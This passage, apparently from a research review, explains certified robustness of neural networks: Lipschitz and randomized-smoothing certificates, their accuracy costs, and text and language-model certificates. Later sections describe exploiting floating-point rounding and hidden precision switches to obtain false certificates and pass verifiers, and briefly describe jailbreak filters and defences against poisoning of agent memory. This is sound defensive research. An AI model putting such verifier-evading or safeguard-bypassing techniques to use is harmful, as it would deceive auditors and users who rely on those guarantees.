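A Lipschitz certificate replaces this search with a single number, L, for the whole network. A network is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if changing the input by a distance d changes its list of scores by a distance of at most L × d.

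Suppose class A leads the runner-up B by a margin m. For B to catch up, the gap between their scores has to close by m. The smallest change in the scores that achieves this lowers A by m/2 and raises B by m/2, and its length is

√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

An input change of length d can move the scores by at most L × d, so B cannot catch up as long as L × d is below m/√2. The certified radius is therefore

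R = m/(√2 × L)

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula as one case of a rule for all ℓp norms. The smoothing certificate in the last section divides the gap by 2 instead of √2 because it limits the change in each score separately, not in the list as a whole.

In the tiny network, an input change of (a, b) changes the two sums by (a + b, a − b), which is always √2 times as long. ReLU never lengthens a change, so L = √2. With a margin of 1, the radius is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. This radius is exact, because the input (1, 0) is 0.5 away and gives both classes a score of 1.

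For a deep network, L is usually the product of the layers' individual limits, which can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can double distances, so the product is 4, even though the two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged. The certified radius would then be a quarter of what it should be.

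The product is much more accurate when every layer preserves lengths, as a rotation does. Matrices with this property are called orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step destroys the property, and restoring it takes a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update each matrix by rotating it slightly. Because the steps are small, a short formula approximates the rotation well, and the program corrects the accumulated error once per pass over the data. They also replace the filters that image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that such a filter, applied to one channel of an image, preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

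Hu and colleagues trained versions with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. The 2-billion-parameter version appears to be the largest network yet with deterministic certificates. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, although one with 1.1 billion worked on smaller images. The approach doesn't extend easily to today's language models, because nobody has a simple way to limit how much attention, their central operation, amplifies small changes in its input.

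### Comparison with randomized smoothing

| | Bound propagation and branch and bound | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Deterministic | Deterministic | Small chance of error, often 0.1% per image |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Size of network | Mostly small | Up to 2 billion parameters, with a special design | Any size and design |
| Cost of one certificate | About two runs for IBP, sometimes over 1,000 seconds for branch and bound | One run | Usually tens of thousands of runs |

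A developer can make smoothing's errors far rarer while reducing the radius only slightly, so Hu and colleagues overstate the difference between smoothing and deterministic proofs when they argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. Deterministic proofs can also be wrong if the software has a bug. In the 2026 competition, the organizers counted at least one answer as incorrect from each of eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

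The methods also cover different attacks because they use different norms. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 111/255. This is slightly more than 108/255, the largest radius at which researchers usually test Lipschitz networks on such images. Changing each value by 8/255 gives a norm four times as large. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports the accuracy of an ℓ2 Lipschitz network under ℓ∞ attacks of both sizes. The network did slightly better than networks trained with IBP-based methods at 2/255, but at 8/255 its accuracy was 21%, compared with about 35% for the IBP-based networks.

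With deterministic methods, a prediction always takes a single run of the network, and only the proof may be slow. A developer can therefore verify a set of test images in advance and still deploy a fast network, but new images will have no certificates. Lipschitz networks can certify new images immediately. Massena and colleagues built one that labels every pixel of a street scene and certifies images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing. According to *Position*, however, Lipschitz methods often certify smaller radii than smoothing does.

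## How much accuracy does certified robustness cost?

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, meaning that it labeled 49% of test images correctly and could guarantee that no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 would alter those labels. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it labeled correctly, was 67%, so it labeled another 18% of the images correctly but could not certify them at that radius.

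The classifier used randomized smoothing, and the table gives the noise level σ that worked best for each radius:

| Radius (ℓ2) | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Clean accuracy falls as the noise grows. A radius of 1 cannot be certified at σ = 0.25, so a developer who wants that radius has to use more noise and accept about ten more errors per hundred unaltered photographs. Certified accuracy falls faster than clean accuracy because a certificate requires a large majority of the votes. For a radius of 3 at σ = 1, the right class must receive 99.87% of them.

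### The best results in 2025 and 2026

These figures have since risen, mainly because researchers now use much stronger networks. The diffusion models that many smoothing systems use to remove noise can change an image in ways that confuse the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching for noise that leads to especially confusing images and training the classifier on those images. The table below also includes LipNeXt (the Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues) and AD-CERT (the certified training method by Melis and colleagues).

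For comparison, an ordinary BEiT-large model labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). On CIFAR-10, a large vision transformer reached 99.5% in 2020. All accuracies in the table are percentages. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows describe different attacks, so their radii are not comparable.

| Norm | Dataset | Radius | Method | Ordinary model, clean | Clean | Certified |
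|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 99.5 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 99.5 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.5 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.5 | 75.2 | 46.6 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 88.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
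| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 88.6 | 79 | 74 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 88.6 | 79 | 64 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 88.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 99.5 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 99.5 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has risen from 49% to 74%. The 74% comes from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested only 100 photographs, so the true figure could plausibly be from 65% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, they tested 500 images with a small classifier to allow a fair comparison with older work. Their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62.8%, slightly below the 63.4% that a 2019 method reached, but they improved on older work at larger radii.

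Comparing models of the same size gives a better idea of how much smoothing reduces accuracy. Sun and colleagues report that a smoothed BEiT model, as large as the one that scores 88.6% without noise, had a clean accuracy of 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1. These scores are about 14 and 33 points lower.

Lipschitz networks have the same trade-off, although they use no noise. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 0.14 and 1, and clean accuracy was 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the older network SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4%, which is still higher than AD-CERT's. SortNet's special design works particularly well at this radius, but at 2/255 its certified accuracy is about 8 points lower than AD-CERT's.

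Percentage gains in this field can be misleading. Sun and colleagues' Dual Randomized Smoothing picks a noise level for each image, and their abstract reports improvements of 15.6% and 20.0% on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.5 and 0.75. These are relative to the certified accuracy of an earlier method that also varies the noise:

| Dataset | Radius (ℓ2) | Earlier method | Dual smoothing | Difference in points | Relative change |
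|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 39.2% | 45.3% | +6.1 | +15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 28.5% | 34.2% | +5.7 | +20.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 55.8% | 60.6% | +4.8 | +8.6% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 48.0% | +7.0 | +17.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 25.2% | 17.0% | −8.2 | −33% |

An ordinary smoothed classifier with σ fixed at 0.25 certified 57.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 45.3% for the dual system, but it certified none at radius 1.

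### The computing cost of a certificate

Standard smoothing runs the classifier up to 100,000 times to certify one image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs at Cohen and colleagues' speed would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. According to Hu and colleagues, this is why most researchers test smoothing on at most 1,000 images. Choosing the noise for each image adds computation in training. Sun and colleagues used 128 graphics processors for 42 hours to prepare the ImageNet training data for their noise-picking network.

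RRISE, published in June 2026, moves most of this work to before deployment. Park and colleagues first run ordinary smoothing on the training images and record the share of votes for each class. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image in a single pass. Because the surrogate sometimes predicts too large a share for the top class, they measure its errors on a separate calibration set and choose a safety margin m that covers nearly all of them. The certified radius is then

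radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(predicted top share − m)

Suppose the surrogate predicts a share of 99% and the margin is 5 percentage points. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.78, compared with 1.16 if the share were known to be 99%. In Park and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing with up to 10,000 noisy copies per image. After about 100,000 predictions, the computation saved outweighs the extra training.

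But RRISE gives a weaker guarantee than standard smoothing. In standard smoothing, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most α for every image, because it depends only on the random noise. In RRISE, the chance of error is guaranteed to be small only on average, over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. The surrogate has no randomness at prediction time, so a wrong certificate for a particular image will be wrong every time.

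An attacker's altered images do not come from the same source as the clean images used for calibration, so calibration does not by itself cover them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes this point about methods of this kind. For a clean image, RRISE certifies that the *smoothed* classifier gives the same answer throughout the radius. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and the proof does not rule out that a small change could fool it. RRISE can therefore quickly estimate how robust a smoothed classifier is on normal inputs, but a developer who expects attacks still needs the slow majority vote or a different proof.

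Zargarbashi and colleagues provide such a proof for their method, ProxC. It uses a test that takes little compute to decide whether to approve a prediction, and guarantees that, on average, it approves a prediction changed by an attack for at most 5% of future inputs, attacked or not. They add noise to the calibration images and set a stricter target for the rate of wrong approvals on clean images. Smoothing limits how much an attack can raise the probability of a wrong approval, so at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, a rate of 2.7% on clean images guarantees at most 5% under attack.

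On ImageNet at this radius, standard smoothing certified 70% of images with 1,950 runs each. ProxC accepted 56% with one run each, plus 50 to choose the label. Using standard smoothing on the images ProxC rejected raised the total to 72%, with an average of 779 runs per image. The method is less practical at large radii. By the same calculation, a radius of 1 requires a rate of about 0.013% on clean images, which takes at least 7,000 calibration images to confirm.

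### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that on some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In their construction, every example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
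- Many weak features, say 10,000, each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Its centre is at 0.03 if the label is +1 and at −0.03 if it is −1.

A single weak feature predicts the label 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example, so a classifier that uses the average is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack, but it is right only 95% of the time.

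No cleverer classifier can escape this. After the attack, a +1 example usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. An unaltered −1 example looks the same whenever its strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. The classifier has to treat the two alike. Answering +1 is right for 95% of attacked +1 examples and wrong for 5% of ordinary −1 examples, so each point of clean error buys at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p,

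accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Real images may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels differ by about 54/255 in at least one pixel value. Researchers usually test changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, which are too small to make two images from different classes identical. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest known image would label all of these images correctly and withstand every such change.

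The two results are compatible because the theorem applies only when many examples with different labels are within reach of the same attack. The reply is persuasive that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but it doesn't show how to train one. Giving a new photograph the class of the nearest known image works badly, and we can't tell from a finite dataset how far apart all possible images of cats and dogs are.

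Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of training data accounts for part of the accuracy loss. When they added images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training data, the clean accuracy of the same 256-million-parameter network rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.14 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Clean accuracy and robustness are therefore not in strict conflict. Without the extra images, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii.

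### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

Changing each of an image's d values by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate with radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to

ε = R/√d

With R = 0.5, this is about 2.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it is 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work for other norms. A year later, Blum, Dick and colleagues showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, whatever kind of noise is used, certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius requires the noise's standard deviation on almost every pixel value to grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. At a fixed noise level, the radius therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

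To certify a 224-by-224 photograph against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, a developer would need an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise would need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. A network could lower σ to 0.46 by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, but this would leave an image of only 32 by 32 pixels.

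The barrier applies to certificates that assume nothing about the network. Bound propagation avoids it by using the network's actual parameters, so the ℓ∞ results in the table come from networks trained for verification. These methods are also difficult to scale. The hardest dataset Melis and colleagues tried was TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. They reached 40.1% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy on it, for changes of just 1/255.

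### The gap between proven and measured robustness

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on how often a classifier is right under the strongest possible attack. Accuracy against actual attacks is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed more often.

For networks trained for verification, the two limits can be close. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on their AD-CERT networks and on the adversarially trained teachers they learned from. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10:

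| Network | ℓ∞ change | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The teachers' certified accuracy is a rough estimate from ten images each. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is 20 points lower than its teacher's, and it is also slightly less accurate under attack. Much of the accuracy lost here comes from making robustness provable rather than from robustness itself. Developers who care only about known attacks would do better with the teacher, but they would have no guarantee against new ones.

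Certified accuracy can also rank networks differently from accuracy under attack. When Melis and colleagues trained another method, CC-DIST, in the same setup at 2/255, its network correctly classified 70.0% of images under attack, compared with 68.4% for AD-CERT. But the verifier could certify only 59.8% of images for CC-DIST, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. CC-DIST may be the more robust network, or it may have weaknesses that AutoAttack missed.

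The gap tends to be wider when a certificate uses less information about the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of smoothing's gap to its use of only the votes. On CIFAR-10, adding an estimate of how sharply the network can respond to changes in its input brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. However, the estimate is not a proven limit, so the larger radii it produces are not guarantees.

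The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack also widens when the certificate and the attack use different norms. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports that an ℓ2 Lipschitz network correctly classified 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which is slightly below the largest ℓ2 norm such attacks can have. The ℓ2 certificate has to cover many changes that an ℓ∞ attacker cannot make, such as a large change to a single pixel.

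### Some classes lose more than others

Robust training can also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. It recognized 93% of unaltered cars but only 65% of unaltered cats. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, it recognized 67% of cars and 17% of cats. Ordinary training on the same images produced smaller differences between classes in accuracy on unaltered images.

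Their network had no certificate, but smoothing can have a similar effect. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021) that smoothing can shrink the region of inputs assigned to a class, and that it shrinks some classes' regions more than others. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the base classifier answers "cat" only on a stretch of length 1, with "dog" on both sides. At the middle of the stretch, "cat" wins 68% of the votes with σ = 0.5 but only 38% with σ = 1. Once σ exceeds about 0.74, the smoothed classifier never answers "cat", even if the base classifier was right about every cat.

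Certified robustness can reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others, and training on noisy images does not always fix this. Collecting equal numbers of images for each class does not prevent it either, because the losses are unequal even on CIFAR-10, which has as many images of cats as of cars.

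## What does a certificate leave unprotected?

A smoothed classifier can label a photograph of a cat "dog" and certify that label within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The certificate is valid, but the label is wrong at every point within that radius.

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues base their criticism of certified robustness on cases like this. A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class, though researchers usually present it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already turned the cat into a "dog", the nearest input in a different class may be the original photograph, and the certificate then protects the attacker's "dog" label.

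An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies that class for every possible image, with a radius of 0.34. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the certified answer is correct for 10% of its images.

This doesn't undermine published certified accuracies, which count an image only if its label is correct, so the constant classifier would score 10%. The objection matters after deployment, when nobody has the correct labels. A developer can still use test data to estimate how many certificates belong to wrong predictions. If 740 of 1,000 test images get a correct certified label and 60 get a wrong one, 7.5% of the certificates belong to wrong predictions. The share should be similar for new images of the same kind, but it may be far higher for images that an attacker has chosen.

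A certificate can still give a deployed system reliable information, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they argue that only the absence of a certificate does. Suppose a developer knows that attackers can change an image by at most 0.3, and an incoming image gets a certified radius of 0.5. The original image lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label may be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. This reasoning fails if the attacker can make a change larger than the radius, and outside a benchmark, attackers usually have no reason to stay within the assumed limit. Someone who can change an image of a cat by 3 may be able to move it so far into the "dog" region that the altered image is certified as a dog.

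Certificates can also help an attacker. A published radius doesn't create new adversarial examples, but it speeds up the search for existing ones by showing which changes are too small to be worth trying. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", since an organization that believes it has a guarantee may neglect its other protections.

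### What a radius means in pixels

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 sounds large on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. But spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it amounts to only a third of one brightness level out of 255. The table compares some other changes:

| Change to the photograph | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| 84 pixels, 8 levels in each colour | 0.5 |
| Every value, 1 level | 1.5 |
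| One pixel, from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value, 8 levels | 12.2 |
| A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels, half the brightness range | 43 |

A certificate with a radius of 1 therefore doesn't cover changing a single pixel from black to white, or making a photograph one level brighter. It also doesn't cover the change that made a classifier label the panda a "gibbon", which had a norm of about 2.7. In the lecture *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, Szyller (2026) calls certified radii "still tiny for anything complex". Cullen and colleagues note that many certified radii are too small to rule out changes that people cannot see.

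A certified radius also means little unless you know how far apart the images in the dataset are. The region within a radius of 2 around an image might contain many other real images in one dataset and none in another.

### Changes that a norm measures badly

If a picture whose left half is black and whose right half is white is shifted one pixel to the side, people wouldn't notice, but 224 pixels change from one extreme to the other, and the ℓ2 norm of the change is 26. Small rotations have the same effect wherever an image has sharp edges. A larger certified radius is a poor solution, because a ball big enough to contain these changes would also contain images that show something else.

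Some of these changes have certificates of their own. Brightness is the simplest case, because a uniform shift can be described by a single number. If a program adds the same random number to every pixel value, instead of a separate one to each, the smoothing theorem applies to the shift itself. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes, the prediction is certain to stay the same under a shift of up to 0.23, or 59 brightness levels, provided the shift doesn't push any values past black or white. That is nearly 180 times the uniform shift that an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers, but the certificate doesn't cover any other change.

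Researchers have certified rotations up to a maximum angle in a similar way. The proof is harder because a rotated image has to be fitted back onto the pixel grid, so turning it by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same picture as turning it by 15. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) mentions certificates that instead replace the norm with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across the image, or with measures designed to match human perception.

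For a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, the natural limit is its size. One method classifies the image many times, each time with only a narrow vertical strip visible, and takes a majority vote. If the image has 224 columns and each strip is 20 columns wide, a patch 32 columns wide can touch at most 51 of the 224 strips. Switching one vote from the leading class to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so a patch of that width can't overturn a lead of more than 102 votes, whatever it looks like.

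A certificate does not help with objects the classifier was never trained to recognize. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label a horse as one or the other, and it may certify that label. The horse is not an altered version of a cat or dog, so the error cannot be described as a distance from a known image.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Most robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Voráček and Hein show how a computer's rounding can produce a false certificate. Their base classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 0.824, adds 0.824 back and returns "yes" if the result equals x. In exact arithmetic, it would always return "yes".

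Now suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and the random noise is 0.0123:

- The noisy copy of the input 0.824 is 0.8363, which the computer rounds to 0.836. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836, so the answer is "yes".
- The noisy copy of the input 0 is 0.0123. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812. Adding 0.824 gives 0.012, so the answer is "no".

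Rounding leaves a trace of the original input in the noisy copy that the classifier can detect. On a real computer, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure certified that the answer would be "yes" for every input within 1.26 of 0.824. The certificate was false, because "yes" got only 46% of the votes at 0, which is 0.82 away.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two. They built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that obtained a regulator's test images could use such a classifier to pass the test.

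The repair is to draw the noisy pixel values directly from a fixed grid of brightness levels. The program calculates the exact probability of each level in advance, then uses a random whole number to pick one. Because it never adds noise to a pixel, the result contains no trace of the original value. The repair raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for all images. On ordinary smoothed networks, it altered certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

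Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified models and found adversarial examples just inside the certified radius for up to 15% of handwritten-digit images on a neural network. They got that figure using ordinary software to measure the length of the change, and a strict measurement gave a lower rate. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't guarantee a fix, because the error depends on the model and the data, and some attacks still worked with a margin of 0.1. Jin and colleagues instead recommend calculating a range for every number, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.

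That protects the calculation of the radius, but the network also rounds when it classifies an image. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier still issued false certificates for ordinary networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, Murray found no false certificates for test images.

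Murray then tampered with the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that can outweigh the differences between the class scores. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found a change within that radius that altered the prediction. With a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

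Murray fixes this by calculating how large the network's rounding error could be anywhere within the radius and requiring a lead big enough to absorb it. Certified accuracy on the digits fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, but measuring some of the errors with a more precise copy of the network raised it to 27.5%. The method certifies nothing for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, as many large ones do.

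The result of a calculation can also depend on the machine that runs it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built this sum into a network as a hidden switch. The network recognized 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other switches depended on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, and each missed at least two of the switches. They offer no fix but expect that a sound verifier would have to account for the exact precision and order of operations of the machine that will run the network.

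Judging by these experiments, rounding poses little risk at practical radii to a developer who trains and certifies their own 32-bit network. The risk is greater for someone who relies on a certificate for a network that another party supplied.

### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a program cannot add 0.1 to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason image certificates don't apply to language models. Text certificates usually count edits instead. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of words or characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

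Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, smooth a text classifier by deleting words at random from each copy of the text. Suppose each word disappears with probability p and an attacker has swapped r words. In a share pʳ of the copies, all r of those words are gone, and the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most 1 − pʳ of the votes, and the winning label is safe if

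share of the votes > 1.5 − pʳ

With p = 0.9, a certificate against one swapped word requires 60% of the votes, against three words 77%, and against six 97%. Seven would require more than 100%, so six is the limit. A higher p raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to read.

Huang and colleagues tested several versions on Yelp reviews, where the classifier has to predict one of five ratings. The average radius counts wrong predictions as zero:

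| Method | Edits covered | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | none | 69.3% | none |
| Masking 90% of words | swaps | 57.2% | 0.61 words |
| Deleting 90% of words | swaps, insertions, deletions | 58.6% | 0.75 words |
| AdaptDel | swaps, insertions, deletions | 57.0% | 0.99 words |

AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, leaving about 13 words of any review that is longer than average. It lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and on average it protects against a change of one word in reviews that average 134 words. Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the classifier and has up to a 5% probability of being wrong, compared with the usual 0.1% for images.

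Huang and colleagues also report that their certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones, but this increase amounts to only four or five more edited words. With a large vocabulary, a single edit to a review can produce about ten million different texts, and each further edit multiplies the number again.

The kind of edit a certificate covers also matters. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that insertions and deletions mirror each other, because deleting the words an attacker inserted restores the original text. A developer who wants to know whether inserted words changed the label of an incoming text therefore needs a certificate that covers deletions.

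Lipschitz certificates are much faster. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how far one changed character can move a network's scores, and certify a text in a single run of about a hundredth of a second. Their network assigned 74.8% of news articles to the right topic. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one changed character and 13.9% for two.

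Because text is discrete, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could check the one-character result exactly by trying every possible edit, up to 85,686 per article. The network withstood all of them on 62.1% of articles, so the certificate missed more than a third of the robust cases. Checking every pair of edits would take billions of runs. The tests used small convolutional networks, and the method doesn't yet work for transformers, the design behind today's language models. One obstacle is that changing a single character can alter how the software divides a text into tokens.

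### Certificates for language models

Smoothing works with large language models when they act as classifiers. *CertMoE* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The method hides random tokens in the input, and its certified radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace without changing the predicted class.

Free-form answers are harder to certify because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so votes can't be counted by matching answers. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that also accept images, certificates mostly apply to single components such as the image encoder. Certifying text generation or instruction-following from end to end remains difficult.

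Some researchers therefore certify the answer to a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour, such as whether a harmful request gets past its safeguards. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a filter that also checks shortened versions of each request. This guarantees only that adding text to the end, up to a set length, cannot hide a request the filter would otherwise catch. Another defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in the request and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. The paper replaces this assumption with an estimate of how likely the attack is to fail, so the guarantee depends on how well that estimate fits future attacks.

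If an agent stores notes between sessions, an attacker may alter those notes instead of the request. *SMSR* (2026) limits the number of false entries among the notes that the agent retrieves. This guarantee also does not cover an attacker who can write more entries than the limit.

### Why no count of edits matches a change of meaning

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a sentence and keep its meaning. The edit distance is then far larger than any existing certificate covers. A single edit can also reverse the meaning, as when "not" is deleted from a review that says "not worth the money". If a certificate for that review covers one deleted word, it proves that the classifier gives both versions the same rating, so at least one of the ratings is probably wrong.

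Real models make this kind of mistake. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on programming tasks. When a single changed word or unit reversed the task's meaning, fewer than half of the models adapted. Yet when 90% of the request was deleted, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests, apparently because the models reproduced memorized solutions. A certificate would count both the failure to adapt and the passing programs as robustness.

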